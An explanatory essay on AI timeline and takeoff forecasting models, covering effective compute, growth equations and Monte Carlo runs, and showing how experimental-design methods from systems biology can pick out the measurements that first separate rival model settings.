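# Finding the measurements that separate rival AI takeoff and timeline models earliest

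## What AI timeline and takeoff models calculate

AI timeline and takeoff models are quantitative simulations of how fast artificial intelligence improves. Forecasters build them mainly to study the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research and development (AI R&D), and that progress will then speed up because the research improves the systems doing it. A timeline model estimates when AI will reach a capability milestone, such as being able to do all the coding at a leading AI company. A takeoff model estimates how fast AI will improve once it does much or all of the research.

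Forecasters define takeoff differently. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, measures it as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start later, at full automation of AI research, and model only the software progress that follows. Thomas Kwa of METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, forecasts only the date of automation in his research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), because his model does not separate coding from skill at choosing research directions.

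Kwa's model is small enough that its inputs and outputs are easy to see. The modeller supplies two time series as inputs. Human research labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year, while computing power ("compute") grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly later. Eight parameters determine how those inputs turn into progress, for instance how much an extra researcher helps when many are already working in parallel. Nobody can look these values up, and Kwa describes his as educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around. The model produces curves over time, chiefly the share of AI research that AI can do. In the median case, that share passes 99% in 2032.

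### Effective compute

AI systems improve because companies train them on more hardware and researchers find better training methods. Effective compute combines both by multiplying training compute, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), by software efficiency, which is how much capability each FLOP produces relative to a base year. Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gives an example in which one FLOP with 2025 software achieves as much as ten FLOP with 2020 software. If a company also uses four times as much hardware in 2025 as in 2020, its effective compute grows 4 × 10 = 40 times. Building an equally capable system with 2020 software would have required a training run 40 times the size of its 2020 run.

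Real rates are much higher. The METR note puts software efficiency growth at 5x a year in January 2026. Combined with the 2.6x from hardware, this makes effective compute grow 13x a year (own arithmetic). On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for a little over 60% of that growth.

A weakness of effective compute is that it depends on a measure of capability, because claiming that better software is worth ten times the hardware requires deciding when two AI systems are equally capable. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, acknowledged this in August 2026. It added that a single figure for training compute looks increasingly doubtful as a summary of what determines capability. Its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by default, a score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many standard tests, or benchmarks. In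 the group's model, every tenfold rise in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points, so either quantity can be converted into the other. The model puts the frontier at 161 points in August 2026, rising by 15 points a year.

### The growth equation

Most of these models take their engine from the economics of innovation, where it is known as the Jones model. In Kwa's notation it reads:

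S′ = R × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, S′ is the speed at which it rises, R is research effort, and the exponent β expresses how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S makes the meaning plainer:

S′/S = R / S^β

The left side of the equation is proportional growth, which is what people mean by "5x a year". The right side is research effort divided by a penalty that grows with past progress. If β is 0, there is no penalty, and constant effort produces steady exponential growth. If β is 1, constant effort adds the same absolute amount each year, so proportional growth falls. The METR note samples β between 0.3 and 1. After software efficiency has risen a hundredfold, a company needs 4 times its original research effort to maintain its original growth rate if β is 0.3, and 100 times if β is 1 (own arithmetic).

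Modellers disagree about what belongs in R. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) counts only the compute that companies spend on experiments, on the plausible but unproven ground that compute holds research back more than labour does. That choice excludes from the start any acceleration that comes from AI labour alone. Kwa includes both:

R = (L / (1−f))^α × C^ζ

L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do; the exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute. If AI does half of all tasks, fast enough that they never hold up the other half, the human staff can move to the remaining tasks and each gets twice the labour. At 90% automation each remaining task gets ten times the labour, and at 99% a hundred times. Research effort grows much less than this because work done in parallel brings diminishing returns, which α represents.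 Across the note's range for α, with staff and compute held fixed, 99% automation multiplies research effort by between 1.6 and 5 (own arithmetic).

The automated share, f, rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, which creates a feedback loop. Better software increases effective compute, which raises f. A higher f increases research effort, which improves software further. β counteracts this loop. If the loop is strong enough to overcome β, progress accelerates without any growth in outside labour or compute. To be conservative, Kwa assumes that AI's share of the work approaches 100% but never reaches it, which rules out this self-sustaining acceleration in his model.

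### Two ways of dating automation

The growth equation describes how quickly effective compute rises, but not how much of it automated research would require. Two families of model treat that requirement differently.

Compute-centric models estimate how much compute advanced AI requires, then simulate when that much will be available. For decades the estimate came from the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain's processing power and in 1988 predicted human-level AI for 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated the compute needed to train something like a brain, allowed for software progress, and arrived at a median of 2050. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE start from a similar estimate but also model how partly automated research speeds up progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the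 post introducing the AI Futures Project's current model, judges the approach's record surprisingly good but argues that by 2025 AI systems' own test results had become better evidence than comparison with a brain.

Benchmark-extrapolation models start from such results and extend a measured trend until it crosses a threshold. The same post gives a simple example that uses revenue instead of a benchmark. Revenue at the leading AI companies was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The post acknowledges that this extrapolation is somewhat silly, because every earlier technology boom levelled off. Models more often use the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes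 a skilled human. METR has extended that trend as a simple exponential in calendar time.

The method needs no theory of the brain, but extrapolating a benchmark trend over calendar time ignores any slowdown in chip supply and any speedup from AI contributing to its own development. Forecasters also have to guess which benchmark value amounts to automation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the benchmark tracks real work badly, and that actual research tasks are messier and the ones AI can complete are shorter than the charts imply.

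### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model combines the two families. In the December 2025 version, the forecasters guessed what time horizon would mark the automation of coding, then extended METR's trend to that horizon to estimate the effective compute required. Like a compute-centric model, it then simulates labour, compute and software progress to find the date when effective compute reaches that level.

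Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more ways of setting the requirement. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers, and the other uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. Each forecaster chooses how much weight to give each of the three methods. All three gave similar dates, which the authors found surprising and mildly reassuring. The agreement offers little reassurance, however, because the same people chose the parameters for every method. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen the output of a simplified uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

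The model runs through three stages, which the December post separates by milestones:

| Stage | Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coding | Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools |
| 2. Research taste | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all AI R&D |
| 3. Self-improvement | Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | AI's lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one |
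| 3. Self-improvement | Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| 3. Self-improvement | Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | AI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The same equations hold throughout, but different terms dominate at different times. During the first stage, benchmark progress can slow if investment or chip production slows, or speed up as AI takes on more of the coding.

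Once coding is automated, the scarce skill becomes research taste, which is the ability to choose directions and experiments and learn from the results. How long the second stage lasts depends on how good AI's research taste is when the Automated Coder arrives, how fast that taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research when experiments have to wait for limited compute.

In the third stage that queue matters even more, and further gains in coding help less and less. The pace then depends on whether research taste improves fast enough to offset ideas getting harder to find. If it does, each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the one before, and superintelligence (ASI) can follow the SAR within months. If not, the acceleration dies out and ASI has to wait for more hardware. The two general milestones, TED-AI and ASI, are the least reliable part of the output,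 because the model simulates AI research and converts research skill into general ability only very roughly.

### Monte Carlo runs, and how far to trust them

Because nobody knows the parameters' true values, forecasters give each parameter a range of plausible values. A computer draws one value from every range and simulates the future that follows. Each such simulation is called a run. A Monte Carlo analysis repeats the draw many times and estimates probabilities from the results. For example, if half of all runs reach a milestone by 2032, the median is 2032. Kwa's model draws every parameter independently, while the AI Futures Model correlates some of them. In its runs, AI's taste tends to improve quickly when its coding does, and early automation tends to go with a fast takeoff.

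The resulting probabilities measure the forecaster's uncertainty about the model's settings. They don't account for dynamics that the model leaves out, so the forecasters adjust for those by hand. With Eli Lifland's settings in December 2025, the model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved these to mid-2032 and 2085, largely to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

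*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that modeling is still worthwhile because the alternatives are worse. Experts are far from a consensus. In one 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone. Forecasters who weigh dozens of considerations intuitively cannot show others how they did it, whereas a model makes each assumption explicit so that critics can change it, helps show which arguments deserve attention, and can incorporate new data.

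The post warns against trusting this model or any other completely, because only some of the parameter values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and thinks that disputes over how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than evidence about parameter values. The group's own history supports his view. Between April and December 2025, its median forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later, more because of better modelling than new evidence. The forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, as the group spelled out in August 2026.

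The model's forecasts have since been checked against events once, and they did poorly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used an estimate from a METR study of the AI company Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress there 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, the model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%, even under their most aggressive settings. They all now expect the SAR in 2027. The estimate is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

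### Runs that agree about the past

Existing data often cannot narrow the wide spread of forecast dates. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, one of which governs whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. According to the METR note, changing that parameter could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too loosely defined for anyone to determine the parameter's value. Matched runs are runs with different settings that fit the observations so far equally well, and two of them can give dates two decades apart.

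The growth equation alone shows how this happens. Suppose two runs both start in January 2026 with software efficiency growing at 5x a year and hold research effort constant, but β is 0.3 in one and 1 in the other. After one year, software efficiency has risen 3.7-fold with the lower β and 2.6-fold with the higher, and after three years about 20-fold and 6-fold (own arithmetic). Even the one-year gap might go unnoticed, because Kwa lists the measurement of software progress as one of the two main uncertainties behind timelines. The other is how effective compute translates into automation of real tasks. The two can mask each other, so a run with high β and quick automation may reach 99% in the same year as a run with low β and slow automation.

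Older data do little to reduce that second uncertainty. Kwa wanted to test his model on the years before 2026 but concluded that this was probably not feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. AI's growing share of that research is the main effect he built the model to capture.

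## How to find the quantity that separates two model runs first

Matched runs that put automation two decades apart have to diverge at some point along the way. If forecasters knew where, a well-chosen measurement could tell them years in advance which run is closer to the truth. Statisticians have worked on the same problem for laboratory experiments since the 1960s. Adapted to AI forecasting, their approach has six steps:

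1. Choose the parameter in dispute, and two plausible values for it.
2. Build matched runs. Set the parameter to each value in turn, and adjust the other parameters until both runs fit the existing data equally well.
3. List the observables, meaning the quantities that the model predicts and that someone could measure before the milestone arrives.
4. Simulate both runs forward and record the gap between them on each observable.
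5. Divide each gap by the measurement error of that observable.
6. Rank the observables by divergence date, which is the first date on which the gap exceeds the error.

The fifth step can overturn the ranking. If two runs differ threefold in software efficiency, but nobody can measure it to better than a factor of four, we can't use that gap to tell them apart. We could use a 20% gap in revenue if company accounts were accurate to 5%.

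### Why the runs have to match

Unless two runs start from the same conditions, the gap between them reflects both the disputed parameter and their different starting points. Suppose AI can do 25% of research tasks at the start of one run and 50% at the start of the other. In a model where staff move to whatever AI cannot do, the speedup from AI is already 1.33x in one run and 2x in the other, before the disputed parameter has had any effect. Measuring the speedup at that point would show which starting point is right but wouldn't help determine the parameter.

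Matching two runs to the same data also rules out some measurements for telling them apart early. Forecasters calibrate a model by adjusting it until it reproduces measured values, so both runs have the same values for those quantities on the calibration date. If software efficiency grows 5x a year in both runs in January 2026, a better estimate for that month might show that both are wrong, but it could not help forecasters choose between them. Software growth can distinguish the runs only later, once their growth rates differ. To separate them sooner, forecasters need a quantity they did not calibrate on, or older data they left out of the calibration.

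METR's time-horizon data provide a real example of matched runs. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four growth curves fit those data equally well and then diverge. With steady exponential growth, the horizon reaches 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033 (a 95% interval). With another curve, whose growth rate rises over time, it reaches that length between July 2028 and March 2032.

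### When data can settle a parameter

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if data can determine its value. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways a parameter can fail to be identifiable. The paper is about systems biology, where models, like AI takeoff models, have many unknown parameters and few measurable quantities.

A parameter is structurally non-identifiable if changes in other parameters can fully compensate for a change in it, leaving every observable the same, so even perfect data could not determine its value. This can happen in the growth equation. Without automation, if human labour doubles every year and compute grows 2.6-fold, research effort grows by a factor of 2^α × 2.6^ζ a year, where α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute. That factor is about 2.24 if α is 0.2 and ζ is 0.7, but also if α is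 0.3 and ζ is about 0.63 (own arithmetic). Both pairs produce exactly the same curve for software efficiency as long as the two inputs keep their growth rates. Only a change in one input relative to the other, such as a chip shortage or a hiring freeze, would make it possible to tell which pair is right.

A parameter is practically non-identifiable when the data are too few or too noisy to determine it. The exponent β bends the curve of software efficiency in a way that nothing else in the simplified equation can reproduce indefinitely, so perfect data would determine it. But the bend is slight at first, and measurement error can hide it. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) recommends checking for structural problems before practical ones. It also warns against applying a result to a model with a different measurement scheme. Evidence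 that determines a parameter in one timeline model may therefore not determine the same parameter in another.

Wieland and colleagues recommend using the profile likelihood to detect both problems. The modeller fixes one parameter at some value, re-fits all the others, and notes how well the model matches the data, then repeats this for a range of values. If the fit gets clearly worse in both directions, the data constrain the parameter. If the profile is flat, the problem is structural. If the fit gets worse in one direction but never gets bad enough in the other to reject the model, the problem is practical. Each point on the acceptable part of the profile is a complete set of parameter values consistent with the data, so two distant points on that part give a pair of matched runs.

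AI forecasters have far less data than biologists. Their model runs often count as matching if they agree on a few headline numbers at a single date, even when a fuller record would already have been enough to distinguish them.

### Choosing what to measure

The oldest rule for choosing between rival models dates from 1965. As Mogalle, Seufert and colleagues (2022) recount in *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization*, Hunter and Reiner proposed fitting both models to the existing data and then running the experiment on which their predictions differ most. *Robust Discrimination Designs* gives the rule as a formula. If η₁(x) and η₀(x) are the two models' predictions for experiment x, the next experiment should maximise

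(η₁(x) − η₀(x))²

If measurement errors are normally distributed with variance σ², the information in a measurement is proportional to this squared gap divided by σ². Halving σ therefore increases the information as much as doubling the gap does.

Hunter and Reiner's rule omits σ because it assumes constant error. That assumption would be badly wrong for AI observables, since company revenue is much easier to measure than software efficiency. Box and Hill's *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models* (1967) proposed a sequential procedure for choosing among several models. According to Mogalle and colleagues, this procedure also avoids assuming constant error.

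A further difficulty is that the defender of a model can adjust it after seeing the result. Atkinson and Fedorov's T-criterion of 1975 allows for this. It treats one model, f₁, as true and lets the rival, f₂, choose whatever parameters θ₂ bring it closest:

T = min over θ₂ of Σ wᵢ (f₁(xᵢ) − f₂(xᵢ, θ₂))²

Each xᵢ is a possible measurement, and its weight wᵢ is the share of effort that goes to it. The best plan maximizes T. A gap adds nothing to T if changing some other parameter of the rival model would close it.

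Steiert, Raue and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental Design for Parameter Estimation of Gene Regulatory Networks*, applied similar reasoning to models about as large as the AI Futures Model. Their entry won the best-performance award in a challenge that supplied three simulated gene networks, with 29, 35 and 49 unknown parameters, and a virtual budget for buying data. When the data didn't determine a parameter, the team simulated the network for a series of values along that parameter's profile, scaled the curves by the measurement error, and looked for the experiment that spread them furthest apart. When they simulated suppressing one gene, the curves for one protein nearly coincided, so buying those data would have been a waste, but another protein gave a clearly different curve for each value of the parameter.

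That contest used simulated biology, but the approach has also worked in a laboratory. Lages, Cordeiro and colleagues (2012), in *Optimization of Time-Course Experiments for Kinetic Model Discrimination*, tested whether a yeast enzyme acts on one substance or two. They first estimated the parameters of both models, and both closely reproduced the existing measurements. They then added a second enzyme, which regenerates one of the ingredients, and searched for the starting concentrations at which the two predictions would differ most. The results of that experiment favoured the two-substance model.

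Forecasters mostly have to watch AI development as it happens, without the interventions biologists can make, such as suppressing a gene or adding an enzyme. But they can still choose what to measure and when. *Near-optimal experimental design for model selection in systems biology* (Busetto, Hauser and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for choosing the quantities and time points that best discriminate between models of a changing system.

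The best quantity to measure also depends on whether the rivals are two settings of one model or two different models. Mélykúti, August and colleagues (2010) point out in *Discriminating between rival biochemical network models* that models with different structures commonly fit the same data equally well. Wieland and colleagues advise measuring where a model's predictions are most uncertain in order to narrow down a parameter. To choose between models, they favour measurements where the predictions are tight, because a model that allows almost any outcome is hard to refute.

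### Newman's indicators

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (January 2025), the writer Steve Newman described the slowest and fastest paths to artificial general intelligence (AGI) that he could argue for, then looked for differences between them without running a simulation. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95% of economic activity.

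In Newman's slow scenario, larger models bring diminishing gains, AI stays good mainly at self-contained tasks with clear right answers, and 2035 arrives without drastic change. In the fast one, AI-generated training data and AI-assisted research feed on each other. Even then, he had a hard time imagining AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs. His indicators of the fast path included:

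- reasoning models improving on tasks without clear right answers
- agents staying coherent for hours in open environments such as the internet
- people giving AI longer and longer real tasks
- adoption spreading beyond enthusiasts
- spending on data centres continuing to grow geometrically
- at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models.

On a short timeline, he expected major progress on many of them in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

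The list covers developments that the growth equation leaves out, especially breakthroughs. But Newman attached no magnitudes to most of the differences, so nobody can calculate which indicator should separate the scenarios first. Some indicators also require judgement, such as whether a model "consistently wows people". And because the scenarios differ in many assumptions at once, agents turning out well would favour the fast scenario as a whole without showing which of its assumptions was right. Matched runs avoid this problem because they differ in only one parameter.

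Newman thought the most important question was how much AI accelerates AI research, and doubted that outsiders would be able to see the answer. They now have a little evidence from Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) inferred from this that researchers' output at Anthropic had more than doubled, though others at METR disagree. In Newman's slow scenario, AI makes the people seeking breakthroughs only twice as fast.

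### Kwa's model as a test case

Two equations govern the model in Kwa's METR note:

S′ = (L / (1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

The first is the growth equation with research effort written out. The second gives the automated share f as a function of effective compute, C × S. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which produces the S-shaped curve. The automation velocity, v, determines how fast f rises as effective compute grows.

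Kwa sets the parameters through assumptions about quantities that are easier to think about:

| Assumption | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency, January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Share of tasks AI can do, January 2026 (f) | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the returns, α/(α+ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns to labour and compute, α+ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
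| How fast ideas get harder to find (β) | 0.3 to 1 |

Kwa samples each range from a triangular distribution, so values near either end are rare. The two disputes below use those end values, so most pairs of plausible runs would take longer to separate than these do. He found that v and β shift the date of 99% automation more than the other parameters do, so they are the natural ones to examine.

Effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v) for the automated share to rise from 50% to 73%. That factor is 4.5 if 1/v is 1.5, and 67 if 1/v is 4.2. If effective compute grows 13x a year, the rise takes 7 months in the first case and 20 in the second (own arithmetic).

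### A dispute about automation velocity

Start both runs in January 2026 with AI able to do 40% of research tasks, and let effective compute grow 13x a year. The speedup from AI, 1/(1−f), is 1.67x at the start. Kwa's second equation then simplifies to

speedup = 1 + f₀/(1−f₀) × G^v

where f₀ is the initial automated share and G is the growth in effective compute since the start. With f₀ at 0.4, the fraction f₀/(1−f₀) is 0.67. After a year G is 13, and 13^v is 5.5 in the fast run (1/v = 1.5) but only 1.8 in the slow one (1/v = 4.2). The speedup therefore reaches about 2.6x in the fast run and 1.9x in the slow run after six months, and 4.7x and 2.2x after twelve (own arithmetic).

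When the runs separate depends on how precisely anyone can measure the speedup:

| Speedup measured to within a factor of | Runs separate after about |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4 months |
| 1.5 | 8 months |
| 2 | 11 months |
| 3 | 16 months |

The table's figures are my own arithmetic, and its lower rows may be the realistic ones. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI judge to estimate how long tasks would take a human. In a check on only 34 samples, its estimates were on average within a factor of 2 to 3 of human estimates, with occasional larger misses. Averaging over many tasks partly cancels random errors on single tasks, but not a bias that affects every task.

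The calculation also assumes that the starting share of automated tasks is known, but Kwa's range for it is wide. A fast run that starts at 25% and a slow run that starts at 50% both reach a speedup of 2.84x after a year (own arithmetic), so even a precise measurement of 2.84x at that date would fit both. The T-criterion allows for re-fitting, so the slow run's starting share can be raised to match a measurement. Within Kwa's range, however, a slow run cannot exceed 2.84x after a year, so a reliable measurement of 4.7x would rule it out.

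Two measurements at different dates would be more useful than one, because the growth between them depends much less on the starting share. Kwa lists repeated uplift studies among the ways to estimate v. He also suggests giving older models the tasks that people now give newer ones, which could supply an earlier measurement. If effective compute also grew 13x during 2025, the two runs that start at 40% imply speedups in January 2025 of 1.12x and 1.36x (own arithmetic). Their speedups match only in January 2026, so good evidence about 2025 could already favour one of the runs.

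Algorithmic progress, the growth of software efficiency, is a much worse observable for separating the two runs. The speedup affects it only through α, the return to labour. With an α of 0.2, the 2.1-fold gap in speedup after twelve months becomes a gap in research effort of 2.1^0.2, or about 16%. If software efficiency in the slow run were growing 5x a year by then, it would be growing about 6.5x a year in the fast run (own arithmetic). That difference is also small enough to justify using the same growth in effective compute for both runs.

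### A dispute about β

Now suppose the forecasters agree about automation and disagree about how quickly ideas get harder to find. One run has a β of 0.3 and the other a β of 1. Both start with software efficiency growing 5x a year, with an α of 0.2 and a ζ of 0.7, while labour doubles each year and compute grows 2.6-fold. Leaving out the feedback from automation gives the growth equation an exact solution:

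S^β = 1 + β × ln 5 × (e^(kt) − 1) / k, with k = α ln 2 + ζ ln 2.6 ≈ 0.81

Here t is time in years and S starts at 1. Over the first year, research effort grows 2.24-fold in both runs, which pushes the growth rate up. The penalty S^β, which pushes the growth rate down, rises 1.74-fold with low β and 3.48-fold with high β. By the end of the year, software efficiency is growing at about 7.9x a year with low β and 2.8x with high β (own arithmetic). Adding the feedback from automation would raise both growth rates.

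This gap is larger than the speedup gap in the previous dispute, but it is harder to use to tell the two runs apart. Published estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress differ by as much as the runs do, and Kwa calls the estimates behind his own model "still highly uncertain". A single new estimate of, say, 5x a year would therefore not settle which run is right.

The direction of change may be easier to measure than the level. Growth accelerates from 5x to 7.9x with low β and slows from 5x to 2.8x with high β. If a method's estimates were too high by the same factor every year, they would still show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. This fails if the bias changes over time, as it could when companies change how they train their models.

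Measuring the speedup instead would help little. With 1/v at 2.85, the middle of Kwa's range, and 40% of tasks automated at the start, the speedup after a year is 2.8x with low β and 2.4x with high β. The two disputes therefore call for different measurements:

| After twelve months | Fast / slow automation | Low / high β |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup from AI | 4.7x / 2.2x | 2.8x / 2.4x |
| Annual growth of software efficiency | 6.5x / 5x | 7.9x / 2.8x |

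Measurement error determines which dispute evidence can settle sooner. If researchers could measure both quantities to within a factor of two, software growth would separate the β runs after about seven months, and the speedup would separate the automation runs after eleven. With today's scatter in estimates of algorithmic progress, the β runs take a year or more to separate, so better estimates would separate them several months earlier. I calculated these times myself.

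## Compute needed to automate AI research

Both disputes in the last section began from an assumed share of research tasks that AI can already do. Compute-centric models derive that share from two numbers. The compute requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all the tasks in question. The gap is the ratio of that requirement to the effective compute needed to train AI that can do only 20% of them. A high requirement delays full automation, and a wide gap means many years pass between 20% and full automation.

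Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gives a median estimate of 10^36 FLOP, at 2020 software efficiency, for AI that could readily do every cognitive task in the economy. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority. He estimates 10^32 FLOP for AI that can do 20% of these tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. The gap between the two estimates is 10,000-fold, though he finds anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible. If effective compute grows 13x a year, crossing the gap would take 3.6 years at his best guess, and between 11 months and 7 years across his plausible range (own arithmetic).

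Kwa's model has no parameter for the gap, but its automation velocity implies one. Going from 20% to 99% of research tasks takes about 8,000 times more effective compute at the fast end of his range and 80 billion times more at the slow end (own arithmetic). The fast end is close to Davidson's best guess, while the slow end is far above anything Davidson considers. Part of the difference comes from the S-shaped curve, which flattens near the top, so automating the last few per cent of tasks takes a very large increase in compute.

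### How forecasters chose the numbers

Davidson's summary post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, describes three parts of Cotra's 2020 report, often called Bio Anchors. Cotra began with a probability distribution over the compute needed to train AI that can do everything, including some chance that no amount would be enough. She then assumed that better algorithms would lower this requirement at a steady exponential rate, and that the largest training run would grow as hardware improved and spending rose. In her model, such AI becomes possible when the largest training run meets the requirement.

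The distribution is very wide, largely because nobody knew how long an AI system has to work on each training example. Training takes relatively little compute if a few seconds are enough. If the system has to work for a month before anyone can tell whether it did well, training takes about 100,000 times more compute than with ten-second examples.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model keeps Cotra's distribution but replaces the steady trends with software and hardware that improve in response to research effort, including AI's own. That is why the model has to specify how much compute partial automation takes. Davidson estimated the gap from several weak pieces of evidence:

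- GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 300 times more training compute than GPT-2. He guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which makes it about 100,000-fold.
- In humans, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. Extrapolated "heroically", as he puts it, this suggests a gap of about 100-fold.
- Automating part of a job is awkward because its tasks depend on one another. AI that can take over a fifth of the work may therefore be nearly good enough to take over all of it, which narrows the gap.

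The brain evidence deserves the least weight of the three because it places intelligence on a single scale. AI systems are far better at some tasks than at others, and that unevenness is the main reason to expect a wide gap.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, also ties automation to compute, but counts compute for running AI systems as well as training them. Together these determine what share of tasks AI can do and how much labour it supplies for each. Users can set the requirement for full automation. The model then calculates the investment path a planner would choose to maximise people's consumption over time.

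Counting compute for running a system as well as for training it makes the requirement less definite, because a system can partly make up for less training by thinking longer or by producing many answers and picking the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which choosing the best of 100 solutions improved performance at mathematics as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thinks this trade could cut the training requirement for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, or possibly more. Forecasters who agree about what AI will be able to do can therefore disagree about the training requirement because they expect different amounts of compute for running it.

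### The dates the models gave

After Cotra's median of 2050, the Full Takeoff Model gave 2040 with Davidson's settings and GATE gave 2034 with its median parameters, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Davidson's own write-up has somewhat later dates, with a median of 2043 across 10,000 simulations. It also compares his model with Cotra's at three levels of the requirement:

| Requirement (FLOP, 2020 software) | Gap | Cotra's method | Full Takeoff Model |
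|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 1,000-fold | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 10,000-fold | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 1-million-fold | 2062 | 2050 |

Accounting for the tradeoff between training and thinking time moves Davidson's best-guess date about five years earlier, close to the 2040 date that the AI Futures Project reports.

These dates are outdated because compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed. He expected human investment alone to raise the effective compute of the largest training run about 5x a year at first and 2.5x a year later, well below the 13x in Kwa's note. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that updating his model for the faster growth moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This doesn't show that his compute requirement was right, because faster growth makes the forecast date earlier for any requirement, whether 10^33 or 10^39.

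Davidson also varied each parameter from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The requirement had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the gap, the penalty for doing research in parallel, and the returns to software research. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis", and varying one parameter at a time does miss combinations. In a separate set of simulations, lowering the requirement's median from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP moved the median date of full automation from 2043 to 2033 and cut the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7.

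If the compute requirement for full automation stays fixed and the gap widens, takeoff becomes slower but full automation arrives sooner, because AI starts helping with research earlier. Early partial automation is therefore ambiguous evidence. If AI automates 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP, the requirement for full automation could be 10^34 FLOP with a 100-fold gap or 10^38 FLOP with a million-fold gap. At growth of 13x a year, full automation would follow after 1.8 years in the first case and 5.4 years in the second (own arithmetic).

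### Measuring a requirement that nobody has reached

Nobody can observe how much compute is needed to automate AI research before AI has automated it. If a company's best AI system cannot do all of the company's research, the requirement must be higher than that system's effective compute. This gives only a lower bound, which narrows the range of possible values slowly. A forecaster might think the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next twelve factors of ten. If effective compute grows 13x a year, the forecaster's median date is 5.4 years away. A year without full automation rules out the lowest 9% of the range, which delays the median date by only six months (own arithmetic).

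In his simulations, Davidson redrew the parameters whenever a draw implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. He didn't redraw the compute requirement, which Cotra had already adjusted. This reduced the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. The same filter would be wrong today if Kwa is right that AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026.

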